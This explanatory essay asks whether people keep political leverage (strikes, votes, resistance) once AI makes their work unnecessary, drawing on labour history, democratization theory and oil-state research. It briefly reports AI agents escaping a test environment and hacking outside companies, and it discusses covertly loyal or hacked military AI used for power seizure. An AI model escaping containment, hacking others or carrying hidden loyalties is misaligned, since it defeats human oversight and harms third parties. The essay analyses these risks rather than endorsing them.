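The staff of AI companies are an interesting test because they work closest to the technology and use it most. On July 28, 2026, employees of these companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter about AI that helps develop further AI. CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that they asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools that can "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", so that AI could be slowed down if that ever became necessary.

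The letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). They came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, among others. The count had passed 1,200 by the next day, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), and Willison (2026) gave 1,324 at the start of August.

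Anthropic says that its AI model, Claude, now writes more than 80 percent of the code that goes into the company's codebase (Fortune, 2026). That resembles the imaginary insurance firm, but it doesn't mean that Claude could produce 80 percent of Anthropic's output during a strike. The figure is only the share of code that Claude wrote, and engineers now mostly direct and review that work, according to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*.

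If nothing useful gets built without that direction and review, Anthropic's engineers are like the claims staff who have to approve every claim. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer ships eight times as much code per quarter as the 2021–2025 average. By that crude measure, the company loses eight times as much code as it used to when an engineer takes a day off. The real figure is probably much lower, since Anthropic itself thinks lines of code almost certainly overstate the productivity gain, according to HotHardware. No public test has measured how long Claude could keep doing useful work if the engineers stopped working.

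The signatories did not threaten to strike. Their letter was a petition to a government, and some of them run the companies, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released its own sympathetic statement, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. It said that AI development might at some point speed up so much that the world would need to pace it, and that the company hoped to contribute to US-led work on the tools for doing so. Because the employers say they agree with the letter, it is hard to tell from it how much leverage the workers have over them.

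The harder problem may be competition between the companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both gain by cooperating but each has a reason not to. A company that slows down alone risks falling behind. Strikes at several companies at once would partly solve this because they could slow all of those companies, but they would not slow rivals whose staff kept working.

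Such a stoppage would take organization, and there are some signs of it. In another letter from 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees opposed what they saw as government pressure on AI companies to give up limits on military uses. They accused officials of playing the companies off against each other, and wrote that this "only works if none of us know where the others stand", as quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. But putting a name to a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a salary, and even so, 267 of the first 1,134 people to sign *Pacing the Frontier* did so anonymously, according to the copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026).

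OpenAI did pause some of its model training that summer, after its AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Axios quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying the breach forced the pause. So an accident, not a walkout, caused the clearest case of a company stopping work.

The dependence argument applies to these employees more directly than to most workers. They want to be able to slow the automation of AI research, but their own power to slow it depends on still being needed for that research. If AI systems become able to build their own successors, as Anthropic thinks they might, a strike by the staff would come too late to stop the automation.

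### How strong is labor to begin with?

Most workers are far less organized than dockworkers or actors. About one American employee in ten belongs to a union, down from one in five in 1983, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. In private companies, the figure is only around 6 percent. AI did not cause this decline, nearly all of which happened before chatbots existed. But it means many of the office workers AI is most likely to affect would have to form a union before they could call a strike.

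The Bureau's measure of labor's share of income in the business sector, which excludes farms and government, fell to about 54 percent in 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947. This measure is narrower than the share of GDP that Kulveit and his co-authors describe as stable over a century. Much of the decline came before modern AI, and economists disagree about how much of it to blame on trade, automation or the growing power of large firms. The low figure is consistent with workers losing leverage, but it doesn't show whether AI is responsible.

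AI may have affected young workers first. In August 2025 the economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used a large payroll company's records to show that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to others since late 2022. Older workers in the same occupations had seen no such decline. Skeptics point out that interest rates had just risen and technology firms were ending a hiring boom at the time, which would also have hurt beginners. The economists tried to allow for this by comparing workers within the same firm, but such comparisons can't rule out every other cause.

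If they are right, AI may be reducing workers' leverage in a way that strikes can't easily prevent. A firm can stop hiring beginners without dismissing anyone. The people it never hired can't strike, and the experienced staff who could may feel secure, or even gain from being harder to replace.

### When workers strike against a government

Much of the research on whether labor's participation makes a difference is about campaigns against governments. In *Striking it Free* (2017), Butcher, Gray and Mitchell collected data on whether national trade unions took part in civil resistance campaigns, which rely mainly on strikes, protests and other unarmed methods. They expected unions to give a campaign leverage, because the state partly depends on the networks of people to which unions belong, and to help the campaign survive setbacks through their local branches.

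Unions seem to help campaigns in ways that large numbers of participants alone do not. Campaigns with national unions were more likely to succeed in the short term and less likely to fail, and their countries were more likely to become democratic afterward. Larger campaigns also succeeded more often, but size had no reliable connection with avoiding failure or with later democracy.

In *Who Revolts* (2019), Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig recorded which social group dominated each opposition movement around the world from 1900 to 2006. Their summary for general readers, *We checked 100 years of protests in 150 countries* (2019), reports that movements dominated by industrial workers did better than all others at bringing about democracy. The evidence for middle-class movements was weaker, and peasant movements rarely led to democratic reform. The connection between industrial workers and democracy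 was stronger in urban societies than in rural ones.

Neither result proves that the workers caused the change. Countries with enough industry to have many industrial workers may have been more likely to become democratic anyway. Dahlum and her co-authors compared movements with periods without mass opposition, and in an earlier version of the paper, *Who Revolt*, they also tried to account for the possibility that movements arise where change is already coming. The result for industrial workers held up. This is fairly good evidence that industrial workers' movements have something other movements lack, but it doesn't show what that is.

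The force of a strike may depend on the strikers' position in the economy. *The Pillars of Protest*, a research review by Dahl, Gjerløw and Rudolfsen from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, points out that peasants may want democracy as much as factory workers do, but many farm mainly to feed themselves, so a government loses little when they stop. People living on a basic income in an automated economy would be in a similar position.

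The explanation could also be organization. Dahl and her co-authors cite research comparing the 2011 uprisings in Tunisia and Egypt. Tunisia's trade unions coordinated protests on successive days, across many places and parts of the economy. Egyptian activists, who were less organized, gathered large crowds around Friday prayers, but their protests were less likely to last or to spread to several sites at once. Workers without an economic role could in principle keep this kind of organization if something other than a workplace held them together.

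Students have little economic influence while they study, but they see each other every day on campus, and one study in the review found that their movements succeed more often than others because they are more likely to use nonviolent methods. In the institute's own data, 82 percent of the campaigns since 1945 in which students took part were nonviolent, compared with 57 percent of those with peasants. So people whom the economy does not currently need can sometimes win, which suggests that protest keeps some of its force without economic leverage. Students are an imperfect guide to how much, though, because governments and employers expect to need them later.

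Even organized, peaceful protest may have become less effective. Dahl and her co-authors describe unpublished work in which nonviolent mass movements had a clear positive effect on democracy only between 1980 and 2010. Before and after that period, the effect could not be distinguished from zero. Recent campaigns have drawn smaller shares of the population and included more violence, which may explain part of the decline. Some researchers also blame information technology that lets governments remove opposition leaders quietly, before their arrest can bring more people into the streets.

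## Do votes lose force when the state no longer needs the voters?

A strike loses its force when production continues without the strikers, but votes have no obvious weakness of this kind. Election officials count a ballot the same way whether or not the voter has a job, so AI could take over every job in a country without taking away anyone's vote. Anyone who expects votes to lose their force anyway has to explain why people with money and weapons obey election results today, and why they might stop.

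### Why elites shared the vote

In the nineteenth century, the wealthy men who controlled most Western European states gave the vote to people who were likely to tax them. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that the elite did this mainly to prevent revolution. The elite could have handed out money instead and kept its power, but poor people would have had little reason to trust it to keep paying. Poor people can revolt only at certain moments, such as during a depression or after a lost war, and the elite can stop the payments once the moment passes. A vote is harder to take back, so it works as a promise of future payments.

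The table applies their model to invented numbers. Four fifths of the people are poor, a revolution destroys about half the economy, and voters in a democracy tax all income at 30 percent and share the money equally.

| | Yearly income of a poor person | Yearly income of a rich person |
|---|---|---|
| Elite rule without payments | 50 | 300 |
| After a revolution | 60 | 0 |
| Democracy | 65 | 240 |

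The poor prefer voting to revolting, and revolting to carrying on as they are. The rich could try to prevent a revolt by paying the same 30 percent tax whenever one is possible. If a revolt is possible in only one year out of ten, the payments will probably soon stop, so the offer is worth about 53 a year to a poor person. That is too little to prevent a revolt, so the rich have to share the vote. If a revolt is possible in more than about 63 percent of years, the payments are reliable enough to prevent one without elections. (Both figures assume that people value next year's income at 90 percent of this year's.) Acemoglu and Robinson think this is why Germany, which had the strongest socialist party in Europe, got a welfare state long before full democracy.

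If the poor can never revolt, they get neither the money nor the vote.

British history fits this account fairly well. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the reform of 1832, told Parliament that he was "reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". The unrest of the previous two decades had included the Luddite attacks and the Swing Riots, so the machine-breakers may have helped widen the vote even though they failed to stop the machines. In the 1850s Lord John Russell tried several times to extend the vote to better-off workers, but most of the House of Commons saw no need. Parliament agreed in 1867, after an economic downturn and riots in Hyde Park, and the electorate grew from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. People across Europe had been reading Enlightenment arguments for equality for decades by then, so unrest explains the timing better than a change of heart among the elite does.

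Women's suffrage is an exception. British women won the vote in 1918 and 1928, and although the suffragettes bombed railway stations, Acemoglu and Robinson don't think they threatened a revolution. They attribute the reform mostly to changing social values, which could prevail because giving women the vote redistributed little income from rich to poor. In a fully automated economy, voters might have no income except what they could get through redistribution, so letting them vote would cost the owners of the machines far more.

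The theory's implications for existing democracies depend on whether elites can take votes back. If they can't, as Acemoglu and Robinson assume, the loss of the revolutionary threat would change nothing. But their examples include France, where all men gained the vote after the revolution of 1848 and 2.8 million of them lost it in 1850. In *A Theory of Political Transitions* (2000), they drop the assumption and conclude that an elite may mount a coup against a democracy because democracy redistributes more than elite rule does. In the table, each rich person would gain 60 a year by abolishing elections.

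*Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (Lizzeri and Persico, 2004) explains the extension of the vote without relying on a threat to the elites. Suppose a town has 100 wealthy voters and £100 to spend. A politician can win by promising almost £2 each to 51 of them, which beats a rival who promises a sewer worth £1.50 to everyone. If 1,000 people can vote, £100 split among a bare majority comes to only about 20 pence each, so the sewer wins. Most of the wealthy voters would favor extending the vote, because the sewer is worth £1.50 to each of them, while under the cash promises each could expect only £1 on average.

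An elite that shared the vote for this reason would not want it back just because the poor had become harmless. But the reason depends on the elite wanting services that everybody uses, and owners who could buy clean water, security and medical care from automated private firms might want fewer shared services. *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform* groups Lizzeri and Persico's theory with others in which elites share the vote to get larger contributions to projects they can't finance alone. People who earn nothing have little to contribute, so that motive would also weaken if AI did all the work.

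Elites may not need to abolish elections to get the policies they want. Acemoglu and Robinson's *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (2008) models an elite that loses formal power and compensates by investing more in de facto power. The result can be a captured democracy, which keeps its elections but adopts economic policies that favor the elite.

### Could democracy be temporary?

Garfinkel (2021), in *Is democracy a fad?*, applies this kind of theory to automation. States have existed for about five thousand years, and nearly all were dictatorships until the last two hundred. Garfinkel thinks industrialization made democracy less frightening to elites. Farmland is easy to confiscate and divide among voters, whereas a car factory is hard to divide and its owners can threaten to build the next one abroad. Industrialists also benefited from some of what voters wanted, such as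 schools that produced skilled workers. Industrialization also made it more dangerous to refuse people the vote, because they lived in cities where they could gather quickly, and a stoppage in one industry could spread to others.

Garfinkel expects widespread automation to undo many of the conditions that supported democracy. Owners would gain nothing from educating people who would never work for them, and protesters would have no labor to withhold. A large class of people living on welfare payments might demand radical redistribution, especially since nobody could claim to have earned a fortune through hard work. Garfinkel says he would bet against democracy if he had to bet, but he also warns against putting much trust in any theory of why it spread. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) similarly argues that democracy arose under unusual conditions that may not last.

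The five thousand years are weaker evidence than they seem. Garfinkel gives examples of trends that lasted a couple of centuries and then reversed, such as democracy in ancient Greece and witch-hunting in early modern Europe. But he also gives examples that never reversed, including the spread of Christianity and Islam. Without a count of both kinds, we can't say how often a trend that has lasted two centuries continues for much longer. His economic argument is more informative because he specifies the conditions that would have to change.

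### Why losers obey

Presidents leave office after losing elections even though they command armies. Political scientists call a democracy self-enforcing if everyone strong enough to overturn an election result prefers to accept it. Adam Przeworski explains in *Democracy and the Market* (1991) that losers obey because they could win next time, while fighting would harm them and might fail.

Eight years later, in an essay defending a minimal conception of democracy, he suggested that a vote also gives a rough idea of who would win a fight. If everyone is about equally strong, the side with more voters has more fighters, and the minority can avoid a losing fight by giving way. He conceded that this no longer holds once war depends on professionals and technology. Elections still show who is angry enough to resist and about what, but that matters to a government only if resistance could hurt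 it.

James Fearon argues in *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (2011) that a government may hold elections it could lose because the alternative is to risk a rebellion. Many citizens may be unhappy with the government, but none of them wants to rebel alone, and each is unsure what the others will do. A fixed timetable of elections helps them coordinate. If the government cancels an election or openly rigs it, they all see this at the same moment and can take it as the signal to rebel together.

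Both explanations depend on it being dangerous to defy the result. In the earlier table, a rich person has 240 a year under democracy, 300 if a coup succeeds and nothing if it fails. A coup is therefore worth attempting only if its chance of success is above 80 percent, which is hard to reach while soldiers might refuse orders and workers might strike. If machines raised the chance to 95 percent, a purely self-interested elite would attempt a coup. If the rich kept their 240 even when a coup failed, any chance of success would make one worth attempting.

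Przeworski's later work gives a reason for optimism. He reported in 2005 that no democracy had ever fallen in a country with a higher income per person than Argentina's just before its 1976 coup. He suggests that most people dislike living under a dictatorship, and that the richer they are, the less extra income makes up for it. AI could make the wealthy so rich that they would hardly notice the taxes voters imposed.

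But apart from a few oil states, countries that have grown rich also needed most of their people to work, so the record doesn't separate the effects of wealth from those of that need. The record is also less informative about democracies that decay slowly. In 2020 the V-Dem Institute, which rates political systems, reclassified Hungary as an electoral autocracy. Hungary was much richer than Argentina had been, it still held elections, and AI had nothing to do with the change.

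### Are useful people powerful, and useless people weak?

Retired people in the United States have a great deal of political power, which shows that such power need not come from economic usefulness. Andrea Campbell's study of Social Security, *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003), traces how older Americans went from the least politically active age group in the 1950s to the most active. Social Security pensions gave them an income, the free time of retirement and a strong interest in what the government did next. Poorer people usually take less part in politics than richer people, but when the issue is Social Security, poorer pensioners take more part than richer ones because they depend on it more.

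They have used this power. When the Reagan administration proposed sharp cuts for early retirees in 1981, public outcry led the Senate to oppose the plan by 96 votes to 0. In the 2020 election, 76 percent of citizens aged 65 to 74 voted, compared with 51 percent of those aged 18 to 24, according to the Census Bureau.

Kulveit and his co-authors worry that a state that pays people an income gains economic leverage over them. Pensioners depend on the state for much of their income, and this dependence made them organize. Their example makes Duvenaud's prediction that people on a basic income would become full-time activists look more plausible. It also makes his prediction that the state would crush these activists look less plausible, since no American government has tried to crush the pensioners.

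The history of Black Americans in the South shows that people can be indispensable and still be powerless. In 1860 about four million people were enslaved there, and the cotton they grew made up more than half of American exports. They could not vote, but under the Constitution three fifths of their number counted toward their states' House seats, which gave more power to the slaveholders who controlled those states.

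Slave owners depended completely on enslaved workers, but they could compel the work, so the workers could not turn that dependence into leverage. Kulveit and his co-authors point out that even the most abusive systems in history were limited somewhat by their reliance on people. Slavery suggests how weak those limits can be, since an owner had reason to keep workers alive but none to give them a say. During the Civil War, perhaps half a million enslaved people escaped to the Union side, which W. E. B. Du Bois called a general strike in *Black Reconstruction in America* (1935). The plantations had needed them just as much ten years earlier, but there had been no friendly army close enough to reach.

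After the Civil War, Black men gained the vote, then lost it while the Southern economy still depended on their work. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896 and 1,342 by 1904, after a new state constitution had imposed literacy and property tests. The Fifteenth Amendment, which forbids racial discrimination in voting, remained formally in force throughout. Black workers could not rely on strikes instead. When Louisiana sugar workers, most of them Black, struck at harvest time in 1887, white vigilantes killed at least 30 people in and around Thibodaux.

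Black Southerners regained the vote when plantations needed their labor least. By the mid-1960s, machines were picking most of the cotton crop. In the two years after the Voting Rights Act of 1965, the share of eligible Black Mississippians registered to vote rose from about 7 percent to about 60 percent. Black Southerners still had some economic leverage through boycotts of shops and buses, and millions of Black Americans had moved to Northern cities, where both parties wanted their votes. But it was the civil rights movement, the courts and a federal government willing to act that restored the vote, after decades in which Black Southerners' farm work was indispensable and had failed to secure it.

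Economic usefulness is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a group within a society to have political power. The dependence argument can still hold, because it requires only that usefulness is an important source of leverage for people who are free to withhold their work. But the comparison is a reason not to assume that political influence would automatically end with paid work.

Those who worry about disempowerment can reply that pensioners depend on workers for their political power. Pensioners vote under the same rules as workers, so a government that took away their votes would alarm workers too. Workers would also have to support their parents if pensions disappeared, and they expect to draw pensions themselves one day. If nobody could find work, there would be no employed majority to protect everyone else.

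This is a reasonable reply, but nobody can refute it by example, because no country has ever consisted only of pensioners. If we attribute the influence of every group that doesn't do paid work to the workers around it, no evidence from today's societies could count against the argument. If the reply is right, the danger grows as the working share of the population shrinks, so a society could lose many jobs before its pensioners and unemployed people lost their protection.

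### Police and soldiers who cannot refuse

*Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025) describes how elections could continue but lose their importance. In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, imagines a United States where automated systems made by large technology companies help parties choose their candidates and favor those who approve of the companies. Voters have no jobs and choose whoever offers the best handouts, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. She presents this as one illustration among many, and she expects people with power today, including voters, to fight hard to keep it.

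The more direct danger is that a government could ignore an election because nobody could make it leave. At present, a ruler who wants to stay after losing must persuade thousands of soldiers and police officers to help, and they have often refused. In the Philippines in 1986, President Ferdinand Marcos claimed victory in a fraudulent election. His defense minister and a senior general turned against him, huge crowds surrounded their camps to protect them, and troops ordered to attack would not drive through the crowds. Marcos fled within days. In Germany in 1918, as Acemoglu and Robinson recount, part of the army was in revolt when the old elite accepted democracy.

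Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan examined 323 campaigns against governments and occupiers between 1900 and 2006 for *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011). Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for violent ones. Larger nonviolent campaigns were more likely to win over members of the security forces, and campaigns that did so were much more likely to succeed. Part of this correlation may exist because soldiers have good reason to abandon a government they already expect to lose.

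Sharon Nepstad's *Mutiny and Nonviolence in the Arab Spring* (2013) compares three uprisings that began within weeks of one another. Egypt's army declined to save President Hosni Mubarak, and he fell. Syria's army split, and civil war followed. Bahrain's security forces stayed loyal, and the uprising failed. Most of Bahrain's population is Shia, but its rulers had filled the security forces with Sunnis, many recruited abroad. Governments were seeking security forces that would not side with the public long before they could automate them.

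One officer's refusal may not stop a government from using force. In Beijing in 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian would not lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. The leadership removed him and sent the army in anyway. A government needs only part of its army to obey, and machines could make up that part while most soldiers were still human. Hadshar adds that a few battalions have sometimes taken over a country by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene.

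She suggests several ways someone could gain control of enough military AI. A head of state could have the systems trained to obey him personally instead of the law. A company could build a secret loyalty into its models that passes undetected from one generation to the next. A foreign state or a company with much better AI than everyone else could hack the systems. She acknowledges that this may sound far-fetched and that coups almost never happen in mature democracies, but those democracies have only ever had human soldiers.

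Automated forces don't have to be more obedient than people. Developers could train military AI to refuse unlawful orders, and Hadshar lists training AI to follow the law among the precautions people could work on now. A machine that reliably refused to fire on voters would protect them better than a frightened conscript. But whoever buys the machines will decide how much they can refuse, and a government planning to stay in power illegally is the least likely to ask for machines that refuse unlawful orders.

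In the model given earlier, automated force lowers the surviving share, s, the share of its strength that people's resistance would keep without any economic leverage. The unemployed can still march and block roads, but they achieve less if they face only machines that cannot hesitate to use force. This danger could also arise before mass unemployment. A state with automated police and human accountants would still need its people's work, but that need may do little to help them, as the case of the sugar workers of Thibodaux shows.

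### Changing what voters want

A government or company could also leave the votes alone and change the voters' minds. This would suggest that votes still counted, since there would otherwise be little reason to persuade the voters. But the votes would no longer protect the interests of the people who cast them.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how well AI can persuade people. Most of the researchers work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI system that tried to persuade them, then rated the proposal again. Nobody told them which they were chatting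 with. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

| Persuader | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The human persuaders could win cash prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics and were paid for time to research them. Before their second attempt, they practiced against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Even so, none of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments beat the AI average by more than chance would explain.

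The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When limited to roughly human length and speed, the AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of about 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across all groups, the number of claims strongly predicted persuasion, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up.

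In the fourth experiment, people decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity Save the Children. Professional fundraisers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence. So AI can change what people do as well as what they say, at least when very little is at stake.

These results do not show that AI can sway an election, because nobody tested whether it could change how people vote. The participants had also signed up for paid surveys and agreed to talk, while most voters would close the chat window. The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, usually about ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither kind of persuader had a detectable effect on new donations.

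If a campaign got 5 percent of voters to have one such conversation, and they responded as strongly as the participants did, average opinion across the electorate would shift by about 0.6 points at first, and about 0.1 points of that would remain ten months later. These are points on the opinion scale, not percentage points of the vote, and the other side could run the same campaign. A shift of this size might decide a very close race, but it would not make elections meaningless.

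Persuasion of this kind doesn't require anyone to lose their job first, so it is only loosely connected to the dependence argument. It would mainly affect people's will to resist, which is k in the model. If AI persuaded workers that their replacement was good for them, they would not use the leverage they still had. But a union or a small campaign group could also use the same tools cheaply against a much richer opponent.

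If both sides have equally good AI, Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the advantage could pass to the companies that supply it, because these companies can decide which positions their models argue for. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and they return without any campaign having to contact them. A slight bias in those conversations could matter more than a single powerful argument from a stranger, but only if the effects of repeated conversations last or add up, which the researchers have not yet tested.

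## What happened where states came to need their people less?

No country has replaced most of its people with machines, but some governments have come to need their people much less. Oil gave some of them an income that didn't depend on taxing their people's work, and better weapons let others defend themselves without millions of conscripts. If people have political influence because the state needs them, they should have lost some of that influence in both cases.

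### How oil money can weaken the public

A rentier state gets most of its revenue from sources such as oil rather than from taxing its people's work. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Qatar and Libya have all at times received more than half of their revenue from oil. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, uses case studies to explain how such income could keep a country from becoming democratic.

The best-known explanation is about taxes. Kings in early modern England and France who wanted more money had to ask for it, and the people who paid demanded a say in return. A government with oil wells doesn't have to ask, and the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar, for example, became less accountable to local merchants after the discovery of oil.

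Oil money also lets a government spend more on keeping people content with jobs and subsidies, and on crowding out independent groups that might otherwise make demands. By one account that Ross cites, Middle Eastern governments in the 1970s deliberately destroyed independent associations and set up others that suited them. A government can also spend the money on force. When oil revenue surged in the Republic of Congo in the 1990s, the government built up its army and trained a special presidential guard.

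The kind of growth that oil brings may also be part of the problem. Producing oil takes few workers, so a country can grow rich without the educated, specialized workforce that organized and demanded rights elsewhere.

In the earlier model, the loss of leverage, D, rises when a state stops relying on taxpayers. Handouts lower k, the strength of people's reaction, and a presidential guard lowers s, the surviving share. AI could have all three effects. People whom the government has bought off could still resist if the payments stopped, but people facing a well-funded guard might not be able to.

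### The dispute over the numbers

Ross tested the idea on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He rated each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and asked whether oil exports, as a share of the economy, predicted the score five years later. He allowed for income, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries), the earlier score and the year.

Countries that exported more oil tended to be less democratic. A rise of one standard deviation in oil exports lowered a country's democracy score by about half a point, and a country as reliant on oil as Kuwait or Nigeria would lose about 1.5 points. Other minerals had a similar effect, but crops, which employ far more people and mostly earn money for private sellers, did not. Oil's effect was larger in poor countries. Ross estimates that a new oil field worth $10 billion a year would lower the score of a country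 of 20 million people by 0.93 points if its income per person was $800, but by only 0.16 points if it was $8,000.

Ross then added possible explanations to the calculation, one at a time, to see how much of oil's effect each could account for. Taxes accounted for about 17 percent, government consumption for 7 percent and military spending for 6 percent. He calls this a crude test, and it leaves most of the effect unexplained. Countries that relied more on personal and corporate taxes became more democratic, but this effect faded within two or three years. People seem to respond to a tax rise right away or not at all. This gives some support to Mowshowitz's doubt that people owe much of their influence to paying taxes.

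Countries such as Saudi Arabia and Costa Rica differ in many ways besides oil, and comparisons between countries cannot control for all of these differences. A stricter method compares each country only with itself at other times, which removes the effect of lasting differences such as culture or colonial history. Ross tried this and reported in a footnote that oil no longer had a statistically significant effect.

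Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, based their study on the stricter comparison, using data that go back as far as 1800. They tested whether each of 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals became less democratic as its resource income grew. Only eight seemed to do so. In 19 countries, democracy and resource income rose together, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern. In larger statistical tests, they again found no general harm to democracy, and often a benefit.

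Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalyzed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* and concluded that each side was right about a different period. Until the 1970s, a handful of Western companies controlled most of the oil outside the West and kept much of the profit. Governments then nationalized the industry or forced the companies to accept new contracts. By one estimate, governments' share of the profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974. So for most of the two centuries that Haber and Menaldo studied, few rulers had much oil money to spend. Mexico became the first country to produce $100 worth of oil per person in a year in 1918.

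The table gives the chance that a country became democratic in any one year.

| Period | Little or no oil | At least $100 of oil per person | At least $500 of oil per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.7% | 1.7% | 1.9% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.7% | 1.6% | 0.7% |

If its annual chance of becoming democratic had stayed constant from 1981 to 2002, a dictatorship would have had about a 56 percent chance of becoming democratic during that period if it had little oil, 29 percent if it produced oil and 15 percent if it was a major producer. Andersen and Ross also found an effect of oil after 1980 when they compared each country with itself over time.

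Andersen and Ross also object to judging oil states by their own histories alone. Suppose an oil state's democracy score rises from 20 to 30 while a similar state without oil goes from 20 to 60. The oil state's history makes oil look harmless, though oil may have kept its score 30 points lower. Oil states did become more democratic after the mid-1970s, but other countries democratized further and faster. Haber and Menaldo had compared oil states with their neighbors in some tests. When Andersen and Ross repeated these tests with a break at 1980, oil's effect became more negative after the break in all four versions, though in one of them the change could have been due to chance.

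The estimated effect is modest. If a country's oil income rose by about $2,600 per person, it would lose one point out of 100 over five years. With the break at 1984 instead of 1980, it would lose 4.7 points. The estimate deserves some caution because it changes this much when the break moves by four years, and Andersen and Ross say they can't prove that nationalization was the cause. But their averages include democracies. Other studies have found that oil helps dictatorships survive but has no average effect on countries that are already democratic, so the effect on dictatorships may be larger than these figures suggest.

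Ross (2013) reviewed the wider literature in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* and concluded there is robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes more durable. It's less clear that this is because the public is weaker. Wright, Frantz and Geddes (2015), in *Oil and Autocratic Regime Survival*, found that oil protects dictators mainly from rivals who would set up another dictatorship, probably because it pays for larger military budgets. If they are right, many of these rulers had little to fear from the public with or without oil.

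In Latin America, oil may even have helped democracy. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites the political scientist Thad Dunning's finding that the region's oil-rich countries were more democratic on average than their neighbors, and that dictatorships with oil were more likely to democratize. His book *Crude Democracy* (2008) explains this by arguing that the rich in very unequal countries fear democracy less if oil pays for schools and pensions, because they have less to lose. In the earlier example, where the rich lost 60 a year to democracy, oil revenue would cover part of the 60.

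AI would probably not reassure the rich in this way, because many of them would own it. A government that paid for pensions out of AI profits would be taxing the rich, whose resistance Dunning thinks oil money reduced. The exception would be a state that owned much of the AI industry, as many governments own their oil.

### Does taxing people make them demand more?

*The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (Weigel 2020) tested the link between taxes and political demands more directly, with an experiment in a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo where most people had never paid a formal tax. The provincial government randomly chose which of 356 neighborhoods to send property tax collectors to. About 12 percent of owners paid in the neighborhoods that collectors visited, compared with almost none elsewhere. Residents of the visited neighborhoods also became 5 percentage points more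 likely to attend a town hall meeting or submit an evaluation of the government, an increase of nearly a third.

Weigel measured people's demands, not whether governments met them. John Waterbury, a Middle East specialist whom Ross quotes, saw little evidence that taxation there had led people to demand that governments account for their spending. Harsh taxes had caused revolts, especially in the countryside, but not pressure for democracy. So people might complain less if a state stopped taxing them, but the state could ignore their complaints even while it taxed them.

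### Norway

Norway sells a lot of oil and gas and is still one of the most democratic countries in the world. In Ross's ranking of countries by fuel exports relative to the size of their economies, Norway's figure for 1995 was 13 percent, just behind Syria's and ahead of Iran's, which was from an earlier year. But Norway was a stable democracy long before it had oil. Its constitution dates from 1814, its governments have needed the support of parliament since 1884, and women gained the vote in 1913. Drillers found its first large oil field, Ekofisk, in 1969.

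One reading is that strong institutions can survive when a state comes to depend less on its people. Norway already had an elected parliament, independent courts and powerful unions when the oil money arrived, and Norwegians used these institutions to decide what to do with it. The state puts its oil revenue into a fund, and under a 2001 rule the government should spend, on average, no more than the fund's expected return. Britain and the United States were also established democracies when their oil industries grew large, and Ross sees no antidemocratic effect in any of the three. In the model, s would be high in countries like these.

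It's also possible that Norway never stopped needing its people. Most Norwegian workers have jobs outside the oil industry, and they pay high taxes on what they earn and buy. In recent years the fund has paid for between a fifth and a quarter of government spending, and taxpayers have paid for most of the rest. Norway also extended conscription to women in 2015. If so, Norway is weak evidence about s, because D hardly rose.

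Without its spending rule, Norway could have spent its oil revenue as it came in and cut taxes a great deal, and its government would have depended on taxpayers much less. Norwegian institutions may therefore have protected democracy by preserving the state's dependence on its people. That would be good news about institutions, but we still wouldn't know how they would fare once the dependence was gone.

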